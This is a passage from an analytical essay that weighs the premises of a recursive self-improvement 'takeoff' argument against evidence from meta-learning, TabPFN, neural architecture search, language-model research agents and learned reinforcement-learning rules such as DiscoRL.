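*Meta Architecture Search* (Shaw, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for both finding a prior and using it. Its system, BASE, is built around one large network that contains every candidate operation at every position, with a probability for each. The inner loop begins at a shared starting point and takes a few training steps on a single task, which change both the weights and the probabilities. The outer loop then moves the starting point slightly towards the values reached on the tasks. The starting point is thus a learned prior over both architectures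 and weights. The outer loop ran for 130 rounds of 24 tasks. Each task was to tell apart ten random classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at one of three image sizes.

This took 8 GPU-days, meaning days of work for one graphics processor. Adapting the architecture to the full ImageNet problem then took under an hour, and the resulting network's first guess was wrong on 25.7% of pictures. The best competing search in the comparison reached 24.3% but used 3,150 GPU-days. ImageNet is not a test on an unfamiliar task, however, because the training tasks came from it. CIFAR-10, the ten-class set of small photographs that the PyTorch tutorial uses, was new to BASE:

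| Search method | GPU-days of search | Error on CIFAR-10 | Tasks until BASE is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 1,800 | 2.65% | 1 |
| PNAS | 225 | 3.41% | 1 |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% | 3 |
| SNAS | 1.5 | 2.85% | 6 |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% | 18 |
| BASE | 8 once, then 0.05 per task | 2.83% | |

The last column is calculated from the published figures for search compute and excludes training the final network. BASE saves enough compute on the first task to make up for finding its prior when compared with the older searches, but it needs 18 tasks when compared with ENAS, which is almost as accurate. Within a few years, ordinary search had come to need so little compute that a learned prior could save far less.

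Most of the benefit came from the shared prior rather than from adapting it. Without adaptation, the architecture that BASE favoured had an error of 26.1% on ImageNet and 3.18% on CIFAR-10. For users with one or two tasks of this kind, copying a single good architecture would have worked nearly as well.

Researchers can also reduce *C*. Elsken, Staffler and colleagues (2019) note in *Meta-Learning of Neural Architectures for Few-Shot Learning* that an earlier method needed more than a hundred GPU-days because it repeated its entire meta-training for every candidate architecture. Their system learns the architecture and the starting weights together in a single run, then adapts both to a new task from a few labelled examples.

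A search is less likely to recoup its compute when the models are very large, because companies train few of them. If a search takes a hundred full-size training runs to find a learning rule that halves the compute for each later run, it breaks even after 200 later runs. A search that tests its candidates on small models can use thousands of times less compute, but the rule it finds then has to work at a scale where nobody has tested it.

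### A learning algorithm for tables

TabPFN is a stronger and more recent example. It predicts a missing column in a table, such as whether each patient in a spreadsheet has a disease. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with the same history of computer vision that Clune relied on, and describes it as a learning algorithm that is itself learned.

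TabPFN is trained on artificial tables. To make each one, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds random noise into it, and passes the noise along through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. Some points in the network become the columns of the table, and one becomes the column to predict. The program hides part of that column, and TabPFN learns to fill it in. After about 130 million such tables, its weights are fixed. Given a real table, TabPFN reads all of it, including the rows with known answers, and predicts the missing answers in a single pass. This is in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed with text. In theory, the predictions approximate what Bayes' rule would give under the prior that the artificial tables define.

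On 29 real classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat the strongest conventional methods, even when each of those had been tuned for four hours. It also did as well with half the rows as the next best method did with all of them. This twofold saving in data is much smaller than the 38-fold saving in the worked example. The competing methods already had good priors, since people had spent about twenty years refining them for tables.

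Training took two weeks on eight graphics processors. At four hours saved per dataset, the time saved equals the training time after 84 datasets. If an hour on one graphics processor costs as much as an hour on the eight processor cores that did the tuning, the money saved equals the cost of training after 672 datasets. Neither figure includes trial runs and failed designs. The original version was also slow at making predictions. With 10,000 rows and ten columns, a single prediction took 0.2 seconds, against 0.0002 for CatBoost, a leading conventional method. Someone who needs predictions one at a time would use up the four hours saved after about 72,000 of them.

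Progress since then has been quick. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops the system, the first version could handle tables of 1,000 rows, the version that Hollmann and colleagues tested could handle 10,000, and the two latest can handle a million. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a standard comparison of such methods. It leads a highly tuned automatic system by 130 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two times in three, and takes a fifth of the time.

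The advantage shrinks or disappears where real tasks differ from the artificial ones. On a harder benchmark, TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better on very large tables, on predictions about later periods, and on predictions about groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Table size partly explains all three results, and TabPFN-3.5 matched the tuned networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows. This fits the theory that a prior is worth a fixed number of examples, so it matters less when examples are plentiful. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage in medicine. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) warns that a network trained on generic artificial tables may be biased when predicting people's choices from data with a different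 structure, and recasts the problem to suit the network.

TabPFN is weaker evidence for automated discovery than it first appears, because people wrote its prior. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes networks of this type as trained on tasks from a "designer-specified" prior. Hollmann and colleagues used random search to choose some settings of the program that generates the tables, but the idea of random causal networks was theirs. For the newest version, Prior Labs adjusted the generator by hand to produce wider tables and grouped data, partly after seeing a competitor's. What the machine found was a fast and accurate way of reasoning from a given prior. That is a large part of what a learning algorithm does, and people had not managed to write anything as good, but it leaves the choice of assumptions with them. (In DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule that came out of a search, the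 outer loop had more of that choice.)

### Pretrained models as priors already found

Large language models may already have delivered part of the saving from a good prior. They have extracted the structure that many tasks share from an enormous amount of text, and they learn new tasks from a few examples. If they are learned priors, that part of the saving can't happen again.

Even an untrained network has a useful prior. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work is discussed in *Solomonoff induction*, found that deep networks mostly favour simple functions before training. Training adds to this prior. Wilson notes that vision transformers lack the prior built into convolutional layers, but after training they can follow it more closely than convolutional networks do.

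Singhal and colleagues tested how much a language model's prior helps, using 13 yes-or-no rules, such as whether a string is a palindrome or whether a 100-digit number is prime. They gave the language model 100 labelled examples, and it wrote up to five short programs that might explain them. A separate procedure ran the programs and kept whichever made the fewest mistakes on another 100 examples. With GPT-5-Thinking, which could also run code while it worked, the method was perfect on ten of the 13 rules. On three of those ten, a small network trained from scratch on 100,000 examples scored between 50% and 60%, where guessing scores 50%. The language model and an early version of TabPFN each did best on the kind of task its prior came from. TabPFN was near chance on most of the 13 rules but did slightly better than the language model on four of five ordinary datasets.

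The language model's success depended partly on what people had already written down. It identified prime numbers with the Miller–Rabin test, a well-known algorithm. When the rule changed to whether the number plus 47 is prime, accuracy fell to 81%. The model did no better than guessing on a rule based on a cryptographic hash, which a short program can also compute.

If pretraining has already reduced a typical task from *k* = 1,000 to *k* = 50, the learner needs about 3,900 examples instead of 69,800, an 18-fold reduction. A search that finds a better prior and brings *k* down to 20 reduces the number only by another factor of two. For tasks like those in the training text, then, the objection is right, and a forecaster who expects a large jump in how quickly models learn such tasks should explain where the remaining bits would come from.

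This argument is much weaker for pretraining. Language models acquire their prior from far more text than any person could read, using a learning rule that people designed. A better rule might reach the same prior with a fraction of the data or computation, and the existence of the finished model is no evidence against that. Much of the room for a large gain may therefore be in reducing the data or computation needed to train the next model, but a search can run the fewest full-size tests at this stage.

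### One saving or many

Premise 6 requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Searching for learners is itself a learning problem, in which the examples are candidate learners with their scores and the target is a good learner. A new prior speeds up this search only if it suits this problem.

The prior in BASE does not meet this condition, since it suits only image tasks. Repeating the meta-training would take another 8 GPU-days.

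TabPFN partly meets this condition. A record of training runs is a small table, with a row for each run, a column for each setting and a score to predict. Bayesian optimisation is a standard technique for choosing the next run from such a table, and Prior Labs lists it among the uses that researchers have found for TabPFN. So TabPFN could replace the random search that Hollmann and colleagues used to choose its training settings. If it halved the number of trial runs, the next version would arrive sooner. But each run would take as long as before, and the next version would have to halve the number again for the pace to keep rising. The search also would not produce a new way of generating artificial tables, because it only chooses values for settings already in the record.

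Language models suit the search best because they were trained on a great deal of text about writing and testing machine-learning programs. But a suitable prior is not enough. Singhal and colleagues also put GPT-5-Thinking, again with the ability to run code, into two existing agent systems for machine learning and gave them the same 13 rules. One of them, AIDE-ML, scored between 49% and 56% on every rule, including the ten that the same model had solved perfectly when asked for short programs.

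## Automated architecture search and how much it has gained

Premise 4 of the takeoff argument is that an automated search can find a learner far better than today's. Architecture search is a good test of this because researchers can compare each winner directly with the best human design. The winners have often been better, but usually only slightly. In many cases, researchers had also limited the search to candidates that were nearly all good.

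### One search from start to finish

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others that classify images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The 2018 survey *Neural Architecture Search* credits their result with making the field mainstream.

The search space consisted of stacks of convolutional layers. For each layer, the search chose a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). That gives 64 options per layer and about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks, not counting the choice of which earlier layers to connect to which later ones.

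A small network called the controller proposed each candidate one choice at a time. It gave each option a probability and drew one at random, so it kept trying new combinations. A program then built the candidate and trained it from scratch, with 50 passes through 45,000 photographs. The score, *R*, was based on the candidate's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs.

The score then changed the controller. Let *a*ₜ be the controller's choice number *t*, and *b* a running average of earlier scores. The controller's weights θ move in the direction

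(*R* − *b*) × Σₜ ∇θ log P(*a*ₜ | earlier choices)

The search makes every choice that produced a candidate a little more likely if the candidate scores above average, and a little less likely if it scores below. If a network does well because of its wide filters and despite a badly placed connection, the update makes both more likely. The good choices therefore stand out only after the search has scored many candidates. Negrinho, in *New York Times chat about architecture search and meta-learning*, compares such a search to a cooking robot that designs recipes and is told only how the finished dish tasted.

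Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate architectures, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Surveys disagree on how long this took, with figures ranging from two weeks (*Neural Architecture Search*, 2023) to 28 days (*AutoML*, 2019).

People still made many of the decisions. They set how quickly the candidates grew deeper, chose where to put two layers that shrink the image, and tuned the winner's training settings. The winner misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. After Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer, the error fell to 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the most similar human design. The best human design in their comparison reached 3.46%, using a technique for reducing the number of weights that the searched networks lacked.

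### The cost of judging a candidate

A search can also work without a controller. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, their program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, made one random change to the copy, trained it, and removed the oldest network from the population. Because the program removes the oldest network rather than the worst, a network that scored well by chance soon disappears, and its design survives only if copies of it also train well.

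Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, in the same search space and with 20,000 candidates per run. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy by the end, and both beat random search. The choice between the two therefore matters less than the computation needed to evaluate each candidate, which later methods greatly reduced.

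One of these methods, weight sharing, uses a single large network that contains every candidate, as in BASE. Training the large network gives all the candidates usable weights, so the search can score each one without training it separately. ENAS, which combines weight sharing with a controller, needed about ten hours on one GPU. *AutoML* describes this as nearly 1,000 times faster than Zoph and Le's search, but its own figures for the two searches imply that ENAS used more than 50,000 times less GPU time.

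Gradient-based relaxation goes further and eliminates separate candidates. DARTS, the best-known example, mixes the outputs of all the possible operations at each position in the network. Gradient descent adjusts the proportions of the mixture, just as it adjusts ordinary weights. When training ends, the search keeps the operation with the largest proportion at each position. The mixture uses a lot of memory, so DARTS searches with a small network and people build a larger one from the result.

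| Method on CIFAR-10 | How it judges a candidate | GPU time per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (2016) | Full training | 21 to 42 hours |
| Evolution (2018) | Training a reduced network | 3.8 hours |
| Random search | Training, with early stopping | 19 minutes |
| Random search | Shared weights | 0.8 minutes |
| DARTS | Gradients through a mixture | No separate candidates, about 1 GPU-day per search |

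The first two figures are calculated from published totals, and the others come from *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019). The GPUs were not all the same type, but the figures differ by far more than that could explain.

### What the early searches gained

The evolved networks did best on ImageNet. Real and colleagues ran their search on small networks and CIFAR-10, then enlarged the winner, AmoebaNet-A, by hand. With 87 million weights, its top prediction was correct for 82.8% of images, a gain of about 1.3 points over the 81.5% of the best human design of similar size. Enlarging it more than fivefold, to 469 million weights, added another 1.1 points and brought it to 83.9%, a record at the time.

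In language, Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies at each word as it reads a text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network is better at predicting the next word. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, their cell reached 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier system. It also slightly improved a translation system that engineers had tuned for the LSTM, a recurrent cell that people designed in 1997. But an ordinary LSTM later beat their cell, after other researchers found a better way to keep LSTMs from overfitting. Li and Talwalkar list that LSTM at 57.3, with fewer than half as many weights.

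The next searches started from the transformer, the human-designed architecture behind current language models. According to *AutoTrans* (2020), an evolutionary search produced the Evolved Transformer, which beat the original on four translation benchmarks. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports that this search cost up to $150,000 on 200 of Google's TPU chips. Its own gradient-based search cost about $1,250, and the resulting architecture was slightly better in three of four runs. *Primer* (2021) also searched for more efficient transformers, this time for language modelling.

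### How well random search does

The early results did not show how much the search itself had contributed. Papers on new methods compared them with random search, but Li and Talwalkar found that some of these comparisons tried only 1, 8 or 24 random architectures. In their own comparison, they gave random search about as much computation as the search method DARTS.

On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping tried more than 700 architectures, and the best had an average error of 3.03%. Random search with shared weights reached 2.85%, and DARTS reached 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar ran it themselves. On the Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9, but a second run of the random search only reached 56.5. The differences between methods were about as large as those between two runs of one method. An LSTM with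 a human-designed output layer did better than all of them, with a perplexity of 54.4.

These results suggest that much of the gain came from the search space. A random search over only 24 designs from the DARTS space reached an error of 3.29%, lower than the 3.65% that Zoph and Le reached after 12,800 candidates. Better training techniques explain part of the difference, but people had also learned to define better spaces. For example, the space that Real and colleagues used contained only stacks of small repeated modules, similar to those in Inception, a successful human-designed network.

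Guided search still beats random search, as Zoph and Le found with their controller on the Penn Treebank and as evolution and reinforcement learning showed on images. But the improvement is small, and it comes within a search space that people have already filled with good candidates.

This is a serious problem for premise 4. If nearly every candidate in a space is good, probably none of them is extraordinary, and a better search strategy cannot change that. A wider space might contain something extraordinary, but it would also contain far more bad candidates. Zoph and Le saw a mild version of this when they let the controller also choose how far each filter moves between positions. The best network's error rose from 5.50% to 6.01% because the larger space was harder to search.

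The early record therefore supports the claim that machines can refine a family of designs once people have defined it. Premise 4 is a stronger claim because it requires machines that can also define the family. Negrinho, who develops architecture-search software, took a similar view of search in 2019, expecting it to give researchers better tools and let them work at a higher level of abstraction, without replacing them.

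### Language models as designers

Language models can write an architecture as code, so nobody has to list the possible architectures in advance. Some systems, such as AlphaEvolve (2025), use them in an evolutionary search, where the model makes the changes that used to be random. Others use them to propose an idea, test it and interpret the result, as a researcher would.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ASI-Arch, a system of the second kind, to search for better forms of linear attention. Their paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, was originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". An ordinary transformer compares each new piece of text with everything before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary with each new piece, which takes less computation but makes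 details harder to recall.

The system tried 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each, starting from a human design called DeltaNet. This stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, out of 20,000 in all. Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The best averaged 52.01% across 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Its improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, but it beat Mamba2 by only about 0.6 points.

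There are several reasons to doubt that this was an AlphaGo moment:

- The winner was the best of five. On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by about 0.6 points, and one of them scored below Mamba2.
- Most of the improvement was on tests that the system had used during the search. On six new tests, the finalists' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.29 points.
- Single tests can move the average a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a human revision of DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points lower on one test, which alone took almost half a point off its average.
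- The finalists trained more slowly and needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, against about 11 for DeltaNet. DeltaNet could have processed at least a fifth more text in the same time.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of designs that beat the human baselines grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This does not show that the best design kept improving at the same rate. A language model classified the ideas behind each design and rated only about 10% of them as original, or 6.6% among the 105 best designs. Most of the other ideas came from a library of about 100 human papers or from the system's own earlier experiments. The best designs mostly recombined known parts such as gates and convolutions.

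*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends this approach to training data and training algorithms. For architectures, it starts from the same kind of library and reports the same nearly threefold figure, so it probably should not count as independent confirmation.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of the 2026 results on linear attention. The team consisted of 16 research agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, and each was given a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Each agent kept its own notes and could read everyone's results. A selection rule gave more turns to agents whose ideas had recently worked, but still gave some to the others. In 80 rounds, the team trained and tested 63 designs with 150 million weights each. Every design got the same amount of computation,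 so slower designs were trained on less text.

The baseline, a human design called GDN2, stores what it has read in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the lookup. The winning design, CFDN, adds a vector that contributes the same background information to every lookup. When the two memories together make a wrong prediction, CFDN corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct whatever error remains. Four agents developed the design in turn. One version corrected the matrix first, which improved word prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval, so the next agent reversed the order.

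With 1.3 billion weights, CFDN beat GDN2 and two other human-designed networks in every category. It scored 54.5% on common-sense reasoning, against 53.9% for the best of the three, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, against 16.05. The 63 trial runs together took about as much computation as one training run of the final network, not counting what the agents used.

| Search | Candidates | Computation for the search | Size of the final network | Best human design | Winner |
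|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 2016 | 12,800 | 11,200 to 22,400 GPU-days | 37 million weights | 3.46% error | 3.65% error |
| AmoebaNet-A, 2018 | 20,000 | 3,150 GPU-days | 87 million | 81.5% correct | 82.8% correct |
| ASI-Arch, 2025 | 1,773 | About 830 GPU-days, including final tests | 1.3 billion | 51.4% correct | 52.0% correct |
| CFDN, 2026 | 63 | About one run of the final network | 1.3 billion | 53.9% correct | 54.5% correct |

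None of the searches beat the best human design by more than about a point, though the tests differ, so the margins are only roughly comparable. Searches that use language models need far fewer trials than the older ones, as one would expect if the models start with a better prior. This makes it practical to test larger networks. It also makes premise 4 more plausible for modest gains, but it is not yet evidence for large ones.

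Giving the agents different backgrounds also seems to help. Liu and colleagues scored each design by its average improvement over GDN2. The full team's best design scored 1.04, compared with 0.54 for a team without different backgrounds. The second team stopped improving after round 22 of 80. Each team ran only one search, and Li and Talwalkar's experience suggests caution about comparing single runs.

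*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) tests whether language models can also define the search space. In its system, AgentNAS, a language model first proposes designs, which get better quickly and then stop improving. The language model then defines a search space around them, and a conventional search finds further improvements. The results beat specialised human designs on 11 tasks, and control experiments indicate that most of the gain came from the architecture rather than the training settings. Weaker language models sometimes failed to define a usable space. AgentNAS is the most direct answer to the problem that random search exposed, because a machine defines the search space instead of people, although the language model's knowledge comes from human research.

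Other agents change architecture and training settings together. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that edits the code for training a small language model on one GPU. The agent beat human experts at this task and was still improving after a week. The paper also proves that the agent converges to the best design its edits can reach, but the proof doesn't establish how good that design is.

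### Small models as a guide to large ones

Nearly all these searches judge candidates on small networks or short training runs, which only works if the rankings hold at full size.

A search that trains candidates only briefly can pick the wrong architecture, because rankings can change with longer training even when the networks stay the same. Li and Talwalkar took four architectures from separate runs of DARTS and trained each for 100 and then for 600 passes through the data. The architecture that was best after 100 passes was worst after 600, and the one that was best after 600 had been third after 100.

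Increasing a model's size can also reverse the ranking of designs. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GDN2 was the best of four designs at common-sense reasoning with 150 million weights and the worst with 1.3 billion. Over the same increase, CFDN's lead over GDN2 on a synthetic retrieval test shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, while its reasoning score went from slightly below GDN2's to 1.9 points above it. Many gains do survive an increase in size. Of about 150 designs that ASI-Arch retested with 340 million weights, 105 still beat the human baselines. Those models were 17 times their original size but far smaller than the largest language models.

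Filtering on small models can also discard the best candidates. Suppose design A always needs half as much computation as the standard design to reach a given performance. Design B needs twice as much as the standard design in a run of 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. In a run of 10^22 operations, B needs only an eighth as much as the standard design and is four times as efficient as A. A search that tests candidates at 10^18 operations keeps A and discards B.

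Moving to a new task is a related difficulty. AmoebaNet-A transferred well from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but *Towards Fast Adaptation of Neural Architectures with Meta Learning* notes that most searches target a single task and may not find the best architecture for another. Success on one task therefore does not establish premise 5. Like BASE, the paper's method adapts a learned starting architecture to each new task, and in some tests it used a fiftieth of the search computation.

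### How much past progress came from architecture

The history of language models suggests that design B is realistic. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of this gain by removing individual improvements from small transformers and measuring how much more computation the models then needed.

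Most of the improvements were modest, with changes such as better normalisation and better optimisers each giving less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because the gain grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that transformers improved faster as computation increased. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend gives a factor of 77 for the largest typical training runs of 2017. For runs of the size common in 2023, they estimate a factor of 352 from the switch to early transformers alone.

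They could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the switch to the transformer makes up 72% of this gain and about 59% of the full 22,000-fold estimate. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed a factor of about 2.6.

These shares are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformers tested had 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures are for runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones used to fit the trend. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and little time learning to scale LSTMs. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two scale-dependent changes would still make up most of the gain even if the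 measured difference between the trends were off by 25%.

If the estimates are roughly right, one architecture mattered more than all the small refinements together, so an automated search that found another like it could be very valuable. But people found that architecture, which weakens the case for automated search, and a search that used only very small models would have measured just a fraction of its benefit. The full benefit also needed much larger training runs, so it arrived over years.

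*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of this dependence. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms, *T* the computation used for training and *C* the resulting capability. Then

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 400. If capability works this way, even a brilliant discovery would bring no sudden gain without more chips.

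The same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. People may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding computation at the time. If chips became the bottleneck, researchers might look for improvements that work with a fixed amount of computation, and might find more of them than the past suggests. The data can't settle this, because there was no comparable period in which computation stood still.

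### Looking for a successor to the transformer

Some researchers expect another change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer, wrote in September that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs remained. Its main argument is that animals learn continuously and need far less data to generalise well, and that their brains are structured and updated very differently from artificial networks. The company accepts that scaling transformers might still lead to general AI, but says that more efficient systems would be worth finding even then.

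This is a reasonable argument for premise 3, that far better learners are possible, but a weaker one for premise 4. Sakana AI mentions recursive self-improvement as one way to find a breakthrough but thinks one may also come from elsewhere, and its new research group gives people time to pursue speculative ideas. None of the searches described here has found a successor to the transformer. ASI-Arch and the team that produced CFDN each improved a recent human design from an established family.

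Sakana AI also expects that the first step towards a new paradigm may perform worse than existing methods, and points out that neural networks took decades to overtake other methods. ASI-Arch would have discarded such a step, because it advanced only candidates that already beat DeltaNet at 20 million weights. To find such a design, a search would have to keep some candidates that look bad and train them at large scale, without knowing which ones will improve.

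## Learned learning rules, alone and together with architectures

Architecture searches usually keep the learning rule fixed, so nearly all the networks they have found were trained with rules that people wrote. Searches for better learning rules are rarer, but they matter more to the takeoff argument because one better rule could improve every network it trains. One of the strongest results for automated search so far came from such a search at Google DeepMind, which discovered DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule that beat the published human-designed rules on a standard set of games.

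### How a meta-gradient improves a rule

The simplest search treats a learning rule as a black box. It trains an agent with the rule and records only the final score. A meta-gradient gets more information out of the same training:

1. Train some agents for a while with the current rule.
2. Measure how well they now perform.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the rule would have changed the agents' weights, and through them the performance.
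4. Change the rule slightly in the direction that would have helped, and repeat.

The third step is called differentiating through the training, and an agent with a single weight θ is enough to show it. Suppose θ starts at 0, its best value is 10, and the rule moves it by a fraction η of the remaining distance at each step. With η = 0.1, the weight goes to 1 and then to 1.9. The effect of η on the weight after each step is:

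- dθ₁/dη = 10
- dθ₂/dη = dθ₁/dη + (10 − θ₁) − η × dθ₁/dη = 10 + 9 − 1 = 18

Raising η by 0.01 should therefore move the final weight by about 0.18. Running the two steps again with η = 0.11 gives a final weight of 2.079, an increase of 0.179. The new weight is closer to 10, so the outer loop raises η. The −1 appears because a larger first step leaves less distance for the second to cover. Many methods leave out terms like this to save computation.

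In DiscoRL, a neural network replaces η, and the same calculation gives a direction in which to adjust each weight in that network. But the computer has to store or recompute the training steps it differentiates through, and over many steps the gradients can explode or vanish. Researchers therefore usually cut the calculation off after a short window. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* notes that this biases the result. For example, a rule that makes agents explore may score poorly within the window even if the exploration increases their reward later.

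Evolution strategies avoid this problem. They add random noise to the rule's parameters, train agents with many noisy versions, and move the rule towards the versions that did best. They can score a whole training run, but each run gives only one score.

### DiscoRL

In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for programs that improve themselves. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bengio and others used an evolutionary search in 1994 to find a learning rule for a network of four neurons. By 2016, researchers were training neural networks to work as optimisers, the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic human ideas such as the value function, which estimates future reward. The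 paper's own rule, Learned Policy Gradient, was discovered by training on simple tasks such as grid worlds and still worked on Atari video games.

Five of the same researchers then helped to build DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarise and which they published in *Nature*. A DiscoRL agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action. It also produces two sets of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, one about the current situation and one about each possible action. A second network, the meta-network, is the learning rule. It reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and sets a target for each output, and the agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to the targets. With hats for the targets and *D* for a measure of distance, the agent minimises

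*D*(π̂, π) + *D*(ŷ, *y*) + *D*(ẑ, *z*) + an auxiliary term

where π is the policy and *y* and *z* are the two sets of numbers without a fixed meaning. The meta-network reads each stretch backwards, so later events can affect the targets for earlier moments. At first its weights are random and it teaches nothing useful. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the same meta-network, and meta-gradients from their performance gradually improve it. Afterwards its weights stay fixed, and new agents learn from scratch with it.

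The search produced two rules. The details in this table come mainly from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments in the search | 57 Atari games | The same games, 16 ProcGen games and 30 DMLab tasks |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
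| Atari score | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods, without training on it | Better still, after training on it |
| Crafter (unseen) | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack (unseen) | Third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | Better still |
| Sokoban (unseen) | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

The Atari score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. DiscoRL scored higher than any earlier published rule, including MuZero, a strong human-designed system from DeepMind, and needed less time than MuZero.

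The results on unseen environments are better evidence for premise 5, that a discovery helps on many tasks. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban differ greatly from Atari in what the agent observes and what it can do. Oh and colleagues also report that the rule works for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the search. This matters because searching with small agents takes far less compute.

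They conclude that the search improves with more, and more varied, environments. The comparison between the two rules supports this but does not prove it, since Disco103 also used almost twice as much computation. If they are right, people could improve learning rules much as they improve language models, by adding data and computation.

The search used a lot of game experience, but not by the standards of ordinary research. It found the best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three full training runs on each game. A team testing three hand-written rules on all 57 games would have used about the same amount.

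The meta-network also gave meaning to some of the unassigned numbers, which often spike shortly before a large reward and carry information about how random the agent's policy will soon be. Changing the agent's later predictions changes its current targets, so the rule trains the agent partly on its own predictions. People had discovered this technique, called bootstrapping, decades earlier.

But people still designed the agent's architecture, the measure of distance between outputs and targets, and the method for improving the meta-network. They also chose the environments and gave the agent an ordinary value estimate alongside the numbers that had no assigned meaning. The outer loop determined what an agent should learn from its experience, which is a central part of a learning rule but not all of it.

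### How widely the rule works

The evidence for DiscoRL comes from games with a fixed list of actions, not from robotics or language. It is also unclear how well the rule works when the environment itself is learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises this question for agents that must cooperate with a teammate that keeps adapting to them.

In a small independent test, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained agents with the released Disco103 rule on six standard tasks and compared them with DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm from 2015. DQN did better on four of the six. On a lunar-landing task, for example, it scored 188 and Disco103 scored 94. Disco103 did better on the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest. The agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, read the games' memory instead of their images, and trained for only 4 million steps, so these results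 don't contradict those in *Nature*. They do suggest that the best available rule in one setting can lose to a much older one in another.

The DiscoRL method normally learns from games that people made. Gaspard's experiment mainly tested whether people have to supply these games. Gaspard ran the search instead on sixteen games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. This is a modest attempt at the third part of Clune's programme, the automatic generation of environments.

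The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the tests. On four generated games it had not trained on, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It scored below DQN on all six standard tasks. This shortfall could come from too little training, since the search used less than 1% of the experience that went into Disco57, or from the artificial games being too unlike real ones.

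### Rules that language models write

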